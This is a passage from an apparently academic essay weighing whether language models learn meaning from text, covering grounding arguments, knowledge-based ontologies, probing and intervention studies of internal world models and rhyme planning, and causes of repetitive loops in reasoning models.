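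They reply that the amount of text is irrelevant because people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But this assumes the octopus stores replies and looks them up. Mahowald and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2 which found that most of the sequences of five or more words it generated did not appear in its training data. This shows that GPT-2 was doing more than retrieving stored sentences, though it does not prove understanding.

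Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on English text and, separately, on a large collection of unlabelled photos, which is then shown a picture and asked how many of the dogs are jumping. The model can learn from text that dogs have four legs and bark, but nothing in its training has paired the word "dog" with a picture of one. They make the same point with a model trained on all the Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but not on the results of running any of it. If someone asks this model to execute a program, it has no examples of inputs and outputs to go on. They admit that both tests are "ridiculous", but say that this is the point, because each shows what the training data lack.

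People who argue that meaning cannot be learned from text alone also cite studies of children. Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television do not learn German from it, and English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room but not from a recording. This is good evidence that children need interaction, but it is weaker evidence about machines, because the children watching television did not learn even though they had pictures as well as words. Language models have learned English grammar from text, which suggests that they and children need different things to learn.

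Machine translation shows how hard it is to test the octopus argument. In 2020, researchers were building translation systems from text in two languages without any paired sentences. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ones trained on translations, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they also suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. If a critic can respond to each success by deciding that the task didn't require understanding, the argument gives us very little basis for predicting what a text-only model will be unable to do.

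### Meaning as a concept's role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, dispute the premise that meaning must connect language to something outside it. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although no such thing could exist, and "aphid-sized accordion", although presumably nobody has made one.

Ordinary words raise the same difficulty. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only as an online record. People who know the word can accept all of these as stamps even if they have never thought of them before, so they cannot have learned the word as a list of things it refers to. Piantadosi and Hill say that people instead know how a stamp relates to other concepts. Someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. Philosophers call this set of relations a conceptual role. When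 credit cards changed what "payment" covered, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

On this view, text can teach conceptual roles because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They cite experiments in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of colour, meaning which colours are close to each other. Given a few examples of words paired with real colours, models could match the whole structure to real colours.

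The colour result also gives some support to the other side. It suggests that the models had already learned most of the relations from text but still needed a few examples from outside the text to identify which colour was which, because a complete table of distances between colours would not show which one was red.

Bender and Koller can also explain talk about things that do not exist, such as tiny accordions, because they define meaning by communicative intent and allow intents about abstract worlds or hypothetical ones in a speaker's mind. These examples therefore weaken their argument less than they seem to. To answer Bender and Koller, Piantadosi and Hill have to show that a language model has something like intents. They argue that a model's words come from internal states with the right conceptual roles, and that it probably does some implicit planning. These claims are about the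 inside of the network, so testing them requires experiments on what models represent.

They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, important for some concepts and not for others, and they expect machines that perceive and act to have the richest understanding. This position is more modest than the claim that language models understand as people do, and more plausible.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes another reply, from Mandelkern and Linzen (2024). People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without ever having seen it, because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. Language models learn from that community's writing, so their words may refer to things in the same way. However, a person who borrows the name "Andromeda" has learned many other words by looking at and handling things, while a text-only model would have to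 borrow all of its words.

Researchers have not settled whether a model can learn meaning from text alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a 2022 survey in which about half of those working on language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In their chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues thought scepticism about future models might be premature, since they knew of no definitive reason why such models could not come to understand language.

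### What the formal results prove

The remaining premise is that form does not carry enough information, and whether this is true is partly a mathematical question. William Merrill has studied it with several groups of co-authors, and their results support different answers because the groups made different assumptions.

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) begins with the Java example. Real code often includes tests, such as a line that sets x to 3 followed by a check that x equals 3. Programmers write checks that they expect to pass, so the text contains evidence of what the code does. The paper gives an imaginary learner an extreme version of this help, in which the learner can name any two expressions and any context, and an oracle replies whether the two have the same value there.

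In a language where every expression keeps one value in all contexts, as in simple arithmetic, the learner can always succeed. It goes through every possible string in a fixed order and checks whether each one equals the target expression. It stops at the first match and records that string's position. "4" and "2+2" lead to the same position, so the learner can tell that they mean the same thing.

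This can fail when an expression's value depends on context, as with variables in a program and pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages, each with its own hidden value M, which may be a number or infinity. A program in one of these languages checks whether some number n is less than M. If a learner asks about many values of n and the answer is always "true", M might be infinite or just above the largest n tried. Both possibilities remain after any finite number of "true" answers, so no learner can get every language in the family right.

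This result is less damaging to language models than the title suggests. The learner has to be correct in every context, a standard that people do not meet either. Seeing programs run, instead of only reading about them, would not solve the problem, because someone who watched the program run for a million values of n would still not know what it would do for a larger one. Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect English to be harder than code.

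*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions about the text's writers, a perfect model of text would contain enough information to tell which sentences entail which. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true.

Their simplest case assumes speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose John has no cats, one cat or two, each equally likely, and speakers have only three sentences: "John has no cats", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats". Anyone who says "two cats" is in a situation where "a cat" is true too, so they are as likely to go on to say "a cat" as to repeat themselves. Ignoring where texts end, the chance of each pair of sentences is:

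| First sentence | Followed by "a cat" | Followed by "two cats" |
|---|---|---|
| John has two cats | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| John has a cat | 5/12 | 1/12 |

Without looking at John's cats, a reader can tell from the equal chances in the top row that "two cats" entails "a cat", and from the unequal chances in the bottom row that "a cat" does not entail "two cats".

Real speakers do not pick true sentences at random, so the main theorem assumes that they try to be informative and brief. These are Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice. For them, sentence x entails sentence y exactly when

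p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of a text. The left side compares the chance of adding y after x with the chance of stopping after x. The right side does the same for saying y twice. If the two sides are equal, y is as redundant after x as it is after itself, which means that x already contained its information.

The proof assumes perfect probabilities, and counting sentences in a real collection would not provide them. Merrill and colleagues estimated that the method would need about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, to handle four-word sentences, and about 10 million times as many to handle ten-word sentences. A trained model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but they doubted that the models of 2022 did this well enough, especially since the formula depends on how often people say the same sentence twice, which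 is rare.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. On ordinary sentences, the models' probabilities separated entailment from non-entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. Entailed sentences were more likely to follow, although speakers who avoid redundancy should hardly ever say them.

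The explanation seems to be that people repeat themselves. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other texts for sentences that the previous five already entailed. Such sentences made up between 0.24% and 1.88% of the text, depending on the source. By the paper's estimate, Gricean speakers would produce them no more than about once in 100,000 sentences. Writers often restate a point to explain it, and the theory did not account for this.

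So the test works, but not for the reason the theorem gives. Its success is still evidence that relations between the meanings of sentences leave traces in text and that models pick up some of those traces. The newest models in the experiment were from 2023, but models that predicted text better generally did better on the test with ordinary sentences, so the results give no reason to expect later models to do worse.

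However, entailment is a relation between sentences, so a system could know that "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat" and still be unable to pick out a cat. The results therefore count against Bender and Koller's argument if meaning is mostly a matter of inference and conceptual role, but much less if meaning requires a connection to things in the world.

### Models that learn from more than text

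Bender and Koller aimed their argument at systems trained only to predict text. They accepted that a learner might acquire meaning from text combined with photographs, or from conversations with a record of whether the speakers succeeded. They also accepted that tests in code could provide some of what the Java learner lacks, if its developers equipped it to interpret them.

GPT-2 fits the premise that language models learn from form alone, but the main models of 2026 do not. Developers train them on images together with text, so their training data includes many pictures of dogs alongside the word "dog". Developers also run the code that a model writes and reward it when the code passes tests, which supplies the inputs and outputs missing from the text of the code. Training on preferred replies gives a weaker clue about intent, because people tend to prefer a reply that does what they wanted.

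The signals that travel from a person's eye to the brain help people learn what "dog" means, even though the signals are not dogs. Pictures could likewise help a network learn the word, even though they reach it as lists of numbers, just as text does.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad sets a stricter condition, that real grounding, the connection of symbols to things, requires a robot's ability to sense those things and act on them. On his blog, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, he discusses a 2025 paper in which Floridi, Jia and Tohmé argue that language models circumvent the grounding problem, and he agrees that the models lack genuine grounding. In his view, they can hold a convincing written conversation by "cheating" with a vast store of text from people whose own words are grounded. Harnad allows that people learn many words indirectly, through descriptions,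 but only if they have learned other words directly.

Barenholtz draws the opposite lesson in *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, arguing that if a model can produce coherent language without grounding, then language never depended on grounding, even in people. Harnad's point about the source of the text is a good answer. People who could see and touch things wrote the text the models learned from, so the coherence may depend on grounding that took place before training began.

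Current systems can also meet Harnad's condition to different degrees. A model trained on captioned images has learned to connect words with how things look, although it has not handled them. It is unclear whether this is enough to ground the rest of its vocabulary, and Harnad would say it is not enough. A proof about text alone cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how much contact with the world a system needs.

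### The same charge against ontologies

Knowledge-based systems faced these objections decades before language models did. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (Havlík, 2023) describes the most famous one, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room and receiving Chinese characters. He uses a detailed manual in a language he knows to work out which characters to send back. His answers convince native speakers that he knows Chinese, but he does not understand a word of them. Searle concluded that a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) but no semantics (meaning).

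Most AI research at the time was symbolic, and Havlík names Herbert Simon and Allen Newell among those who equated intelligence with manipulating symbols. The manual in Searle's room looks more like OntoGen than like a neural network. With enough patience, someone who knew no English could follow OntoGen's rules from FASTEN-18 to "Tom secured a painting to the wall". Even without knowing anything about boats, that person would reject "moor" because its entry requires a symbol that is missing.

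Havlík gives a simpler example of a symbolic program, which draws "a red circle on the sea" by choosing from three colours, three shapes and three backgrounds. It can match the request perfectly, but few people would say that it understands "red". Havlík thinks neural networks escape this objection and weaken Searle's case, because they can now do things that Searle took to be specifically biological, such as recognising faces. This does weaken Searle's claims about the brain, but it does not refute the Chinese room argument, which already grants that the answers are perfect, so better performance cannot change its conclusion.

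Harnad's grounding problem (1990) applies even more directly. As Bender and Koller summarise it, someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn the language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. An ontology has the same structure. *Natural Language Understanding (NLU, not NLP) in Cognitive Systems* (McShane, 2017) represents the sentence "A brown squirrel is eating a nut" as an instance of INGEST with a SQUIRREL as its agent. The entry for INGEST lists ANIMAL as its typical agent, and the entry for ANIMAL leads to more entries. The agent's memory of particular things does not solve the problem, because entries for London or Paris as instances of CITY, an example from *The Static Knowledge Sources*, another chapter of Nirenburg and Raskin's book, are only more symbols.

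The AI researcher Drew McDermott had already warned colleagues about this in 1976. Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* (2026) explains McDermott's phrase as giving parts of a program intuitive names without evidence that the names apply. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, lists this as one of three mistakes that McDermott's paper criticised. For example, if someone replaced the label FASTEN with X417 everywhere in OntoAgent, the developers would find the system harder to read, but the program would work as before and produce the same sentence about Tom, because it makes no use of the English name. In *Primitives and Words* (1975), Wilks asked the related question of what distinguishes, if anything, the basic elements of such systems from words.

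Advocates of ontologies have several replies to McDermott. One, from McShane, is that concepts are different from words. The lexicon has three senses of "eat", and the system needs to find the words "away at" before it can choose the sense in "The rust ate away at the pipe". Separating INGEST from "eat" lets the program record which sense it has chosen. This helps resolve ambiguity, but an arbitrary label such as X417 would work just as well as INGEST, so the distinction does not answer McDermott's objection.

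Nirenburg and Raskin give a more philosophical answer in their chapter *Formal Ontology and the Needs of Ontological Semantics*, which says that an ontology represents what people know about things, not the things themselves. Unicorns and goats have the same status in it, because people have concepts of both. A sentence can be meaningful even if it says that apples fall upwards. This view is very close to Piantadosi and Hill's defence of language models. If an ontology can represent meaning without connecting to real goats, then critics cannot use a language model's lack of such a connection to show that it has no meanings.

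William Rapaport replies to Searle's Chinese room argument in *What Did You Mean by That?*. Semantics normally relates symbols to things outside the system. But if the system also contains its own representations of those things, semantics becomes a relation between two sets of internal symbols, which rules for manipulating symbols can handle. Rapaport concludes that syntax is sufficient for the semantics a computer needs to understand and produce language. Searle could object that the internal representations are just more symbols that the person in the room doesn't understand. If Rapaport is right, his argument also applies to a network that learns suitable representations instead of having people write them by hand.

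The strongest answer is to connect the ontology to something outside it. McShane says that understanding language requires an agent with memory, goals and other sources of perception, including simulated vision. In one prototype for training doctors, virtual patients had simulated bodies and minds, so a word for a symptom could correspond to a state of the body. When one of the later OntoAgent robots reports that it has found the lost keys, its word "keys", unlike a dictionary entry, is connected to objects in its simulated surroundings.

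Grounding comes from a robot's sensors and actions, which developers can attach to a neural network as well as to an explicit ontology. The choice between an ontology and learned representations therefore does not decide whether a system has grounding. It does affect how people can check the system's knowledge, since a developer can open an ontology's entry for INGEST and read it.

These arguments therefore give little support to Premise 3 as a reason to favour knowledge-based generation. If conceptual roles are enough for meaning, knowledge-based and statistical systems can both have some. If meaning requires contact with the world, an ontology on its own does no better than a model trained only on text, and current language models have more contact than either. If Searle is right that no program can understand, OntoAgent does not understand either.

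If understanding means computing an explicit meaning, as in McShane's narrower sense, then premise 3 is true, but it means only that language models are not knowledge-based systems. To support a stronger claim, the critics need evidence about what the models represent internally and what mistakes current models make.

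## Whether language models form meaning representations of their own

According to premise 4 of the critics' argument, language models make errors because they lack explicit meaning representations. Nobody writes such representations into a language model, but a network might develop something similar during training, because keeping track of the situation in a text helps to predict the next word.

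When a network processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers want to know whether these numbers encode a situation, such as which beakers are full or where the pieces stand on a board. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of networks trained on board games, recent work has settled on a working definition of a "world model" as an internal representation that is sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. This definition leaves open the philosophical question of whether such a representation counts as meaning.

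### Reading a state and then changing it

Researchers usually start by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact about the situation from the activations. If the probe is also correct on texts it was not trained on, the activations contain information about that fact.

Successful probing does not prove that a network has formed a meaning representation, because a flexible probe may work out the answer itself from traces of the input, and the network may not use the information. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, even though counting in twos does not require a plan.

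The second step is therefore an intervention. Researchers change the activations to encode a different state, run the rest of the network, and check whether its output fits the new state. If it does, the network was using that information.

The classic example is *Emergent World Representations*, in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Othello players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over any opposing discs they trap. Each move was a token naming a square. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, so the network had to learn which squares were neighbours.

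The model's top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. Memorizing games could not explain this improvement, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that started with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe got about 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with about 26% for similar probes on an untrained network. The untrained network is an important baseline because it shows how accurate a probe can be when the network has learned nothing.

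The researchers changed the colour of one disc in the network's internal board and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They did this for 1,000 positions that can occur in play and 1,000 that cannot. The average number of errors was 0.12 for the possible positions and 0.06 for the impossible ones. Without the intervention, the averages were 2.68 and 2.59. The impossible positions are the harder test because the network cannot have learned what to do in them from any game.

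Li and colleagues' simplest probes, which were linear, had failed on more than 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why. The network records discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, and linear probes work well when they are trained to detect those categories instead of black and white. So a failed probe does not prove much either, because the researchers may have been looking for the wrong thing.

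The Othello network shows that a system can form a representation of a situation without people writing one for it. But Othello has an exact state and a vocabulary of 60 moves, while ordinary language is much messier.

### Authors, beakers and opposites

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models learn something about the people who wrote the text. A writer has beliefs and desires, which lead to an intention to communicate and then to words. The model is trained only on the words, but it can predict them better if it infers the beliefs and intentions that led to them.

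Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and a third believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of their articles without labeling who wrote each one. A probe could identify the type of author from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for the first type of author, it wrote text consistent with that author's beliefs 89% of the time.

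For real language, Andreas cites a 2021 experiment with two early language models, BART and T5, on text adventures and simple laboratory procedures. Probes could read the state of objects from the activations with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied it. When the researchers edited the representation of a beaker to make the beaker empty, the model never produced an instruction to pour it out. On a small scale, the model did what the critics want a generator to do and consulted a record of the situation before choosing words.

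Andreas's account also supports part of the critics' case. A person usually has a belief before starting a sentence, but a model picks up its imagined author's beliefs as it generates text. If random sampling happens to produce "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient", the model has to continue as an author who believes that rutabagas are sentient. Andreas describes the representations found so far as narrow and useful for particular tasks, not as general representations of belief. Later training to answer as one helpful assistant presumably limits the range of authors a model imitates, but these experiments did not test that.

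Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found representations that look more like the concepts in an ontology. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. Because a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, they trained a second network to imitate parts of Claude using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They used the features to form hypotheses about how Claude worked, then tested these by intervening in Claude itself.

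In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. They could also replace the features for "small" with those for "hot", or change the language of the answer without changing its meaning.

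OntoAgent's concept FASTEN is also independent of any particular verb, and the experiment suggests that Claude developed some language-neutral concepts without anyone writing them. Anthropic calls this "a degree of conceptual universality", which is suitably cautious because the synonym features needed six times their normal strength to change the answer, and the shared features were more strongly connected to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

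Another experiment tested whether Claude used a fact stated in neither the question nor the answer, that Dallas is in Texas. Claude correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced its features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore helped produce the answer, although they also found evidence of a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

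### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues used rhyming couplets to test whether a model that outputs one token at a time can decide anything in advance, as content specification requires. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

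So a program can output one word at a time and already have selected a later one. But choosing a rhyme involves much less than content specification. OntoGen starts with a complete proposition about who did what, whereas Claude had only one or two candidate words. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some plans, or Claude may not always make them.

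Hanna and Ameisen say a model plans when its internal representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write a suitable lead-in (backward planning). They tested this on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must already represent "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Removing the "accountant" features made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had wrongly chosen "a".

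Their results for couplets were weaker. When they replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without this intervention, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering Gemma2 9B towards a different rhyme tends to change the rest of the line as well as its last word. Hanna and Ameisen saw such changes too, but the new lines in their tests were no better than the original ones at leading up to the new rhyme.

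Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show why probes alone are not enough. In the largest models of three families, a probe could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, but replacing the activations there changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other two models kept drawing on the last word of the first line, so they could rhyme without using the information at the line break. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four small models and found almost no effect at the line break.

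| Study | Model | Change made before the second line or the line being tested | Lines that took the new rhyme or word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | added features for a chosen word | 70% |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 8 and 14 billion parameters | replaced the rhyme features | about 40% |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma-3-27B | replaced the activations at the line break | 63% |
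| Ma and Rui | Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | replaced the activations at the line break | close to 0% |
| Jacopin | models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | replaced the activations at the line break | 11 of 1,260, against 4 with no change |

These figures come from different methods, so they can't be used to rank the models. Jacopin calls the negative result a boundary condition, not a refutation. That seems right, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably much larger than any of the four models. Some language models sometimes plan ahead, but not all of them do so whenever it would help. Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger models, although Ma and Rui's 70-billion-parameter model did not use the line break at all. None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026.

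Models can also plan by writing out their reasoning before they answer. This is closer to deciding what to say, although the plan is ordinary text rather than a formal representation.

### Good predictions from a poor map

A model may predict well without recovering the structure behind its data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

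Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. They trained three networks on rides, each given as a start, a destination and a sequence of turns such as "north, east, north", without giving them a map. One learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with some variation, and one from random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal turn, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

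Vafa and colleagues then compared different routes to the same intersection. If two taxis are in the same place and have the same destination, the same onward routes are open to both, however they got there. A perfect map would score 1 on this test. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, the one trained on varied routes scored 0.05, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. A map reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets.

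In a test of detours, replacing 1% of the networks' choices with random legal turns cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69% for the shortest-route network and from 96% to 52% for the varied-route one. The random-walk network stayed at 99%, and still produced 74% valid routes when random turns replaced three-quarters of its choices. Training data clearly makes a large difference. In Othello, too, the network trained on random games did well on these tests, while the one trained on championship games did badly.

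They also tested ordinary language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on recognising when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements. This result challenges claims about language models more directly than the taxi result does, though GPT-4 is now an old model.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network to predict the orbits of planets. Its predictions were almost perfect. But when they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, the results implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. Networks trained on Othello often recovered just enough of the board to work out the legal moves. A plausible explanation is that training a network to predict the next word does not reward it for distinguishing two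 situations if the same words can come next in both.

Two replies appeared in 2026. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk taxi network and found representations of nearly all the intersections. They could "teleport" the taxi by changing the network's representation of its position to one next to the destination, and the network then chose the turn that would finish the ride from there. This worked in at least one case for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. They also found a representation of the direction to the destination. Removing it left the turns legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach.

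Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the network's illegal turns to interference. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and when the signal for the current position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can override it. This happened most on long rides that were still far from their destination, a situation that was very rare in training. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the noise prevented many of the errors.

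They call the map "highly faithful", which slightly overstates the result. When they activated an intersection and gave the network a turn to make, the correct next intersection responded most strongly for 76.6% of streets. Their detailed analysis also concerns the random-walk network, which had handled detours best. Still, it shows that the reconstructed map was misleading, because a network can have a fairly good map and lose track of its position.

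This complicates premise 4, because the errors came from unreliable use of a representation rather than the lack of one. However, an ontology stores each concept separately, so a weak signal cannot make a system mistake a painting for a wall. The critics could therefore defend the narrower premise that explicit representations avoid some errors that overlapping ones allow.

The other reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), concerns the planets. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens and had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, and their network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newton's forces. So this kind of network can learn the underlying law,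 but it needed changes made by people who already knew what a good solution looked like.

A different training objective may also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a score of 0.71 for recognising equivalent taxi routes, the highest among the training methods it compared.

### What a correct proof requires

Some texts are useful only if their content is correct, and a program can check this without looking inside the model. One example is the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The Quantum Insider reported in November 2026 that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem means that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer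 reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

Lean, a proof checker, has certified the proof. It requires the theorem and the proof in a formal language and verifies that every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps, so a single invalid step leads it to reject the proof, however convincing the text sounds. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original conjecture. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, wrote that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. He also notes in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an internal OpenAI model recently solved ten more significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

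Fluency alone could not have produced this proof. The system had no existing proof to copy, and there are far too many possible texts of that length to find a valid one by chance. Even if it made many failed attempts, something in the system must have used the mathematics to guide the search. This is strong evidence that a language model can help produce new and correct content without a hand-written ontology of the subject.

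It is weaker evidence about how the model represents that content. Vafa and colleagues' experiments show that correct output does not reveal the mechanism behind it. A multi-day run by a research system also differs from a model writing a reply in one go.

Everyday language also makes different demands from mathematics. A mathematical problem comes with definitions, and Lean can check the answer, but no checker can determine whether someone who says "It's cold in here" wants the window closed. A model that can prove theorems may still misjudge what the speaker wants or miss an unmentioned fact about the room.

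### Representations that people can read

Even if language models have representations of meaning, people cannot read them directly. Lindsey and colleagues had to infer what each feature stood for from the texts that activated it. They say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

McDermott's warning about giving parts of a program wishful names applies here too. A feature labelled "rabbit" might respond to something slightly different. Researchers can partly guard against this by intervening on the feature and checking whether it affects the output as its label suggests, but they have to do this for one feature or group of features at a time.

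Editing a network's representations is harder still. In the taxi network, 90% of the variation among 4,516 intersection patterns fits into 244 dimensions, so strengthening one pattern also activates others that overlap with it. In OntoAgent, by contrast, a developer who finds that FASTEN allows the wrong kind of destination can read the restriction in its entry and change it. The change may unexpectedly affect other entries that inherit from FASTEN, but the developer can trace those links because people wrote the knowledge base in a human-readable form.

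## Repetition and what causes it

McShane and Leon list repetitive text first among the errors they blame on a lack of understanding. But not all repetition is an error, since writers restate a point to explain it and a calculation may need the same expression many times.

Researchers therefore define the failure narrowly. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) counts a response as a persistent loop only if the model keeps repeating the same wording and never finishes, so the program has to stop it at a fixed length. A deliberate restatement followed by a normal ending does not count.

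### The most probable text is repetitive

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which a mid-sized version of GPT-2 continued the openings of 5,000 web texts for up to 200 tokens. A continuation counted as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase repeated at least three times. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of continuations were repetitive. The figure was 28.94% with beam search, which develops several candidate texts at once and returns the most probable one, and 0.28% for texts written by people. In one example, beam search continued a story about unicorns by naming the same Mexican university over and over.

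A more thorough search for probable text would not help, because GPT-2 assigned these loops a higher probability than human writing. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human writing is less probable because people avoid stating the obvious. Ordinary text keeps moving from predictable words to less predictable, more informative ones, and a program that always picks the most likely continuation leaves those out.

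Their remedy was nucleus (top-p) sampling. At each step, the program keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95, discards the rest and draws at random from the set. This cut repetition to 0.36%. The network was the same, so the rule for choosing tokens accounts for nearly all the difference. But the text did not always make sense. One continuation of a news story about stranded whales no longer looped but seemed to confuse whales with birds. Whether a text repeats itself is therefore poor evidence of whether the program understands language.

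### Loops in reasoning models

By 2023, loops had become fairly rare in models trained to follow instructions, but they returned in reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times.

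| Model | Responses that looped with greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 76% |
| the same, 7 billion | 49% |
| the same, 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |

The definition is strict to avoid counting harmless repetition. When Pipis and colleagues looked for any 10-token sequence that appeared 10 times, QwQ-32B's rate rose from 4% to 49%. They inspected responses that only this looser test had flagged, and in nearly all of them the repetition was harmless, such as an algebraic expression used many times.

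The last three rows of the table give the best clue to the cause. OpenThinker3 is a "distilled" model, meaning it learned from text written by another model, its teacher. A student that learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so the extra loops must come from errors in learning. Most of the models also looped more on hard problems. The smaller OpenThinker3 looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest.

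In *Circular Reasoning*, however, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found no significant correlation between a model's size and how often it looped. They tested models on LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks they built to provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and logical paradoxes. The looping rate of the distilled Qwen models fell with size, from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, but in the newer Qwen3 family it stayed close to 30% from 8 to 32 billion. Size seems to help within some families, but differences in training can easily outweigh its effect.

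### How an easy step beats the right one

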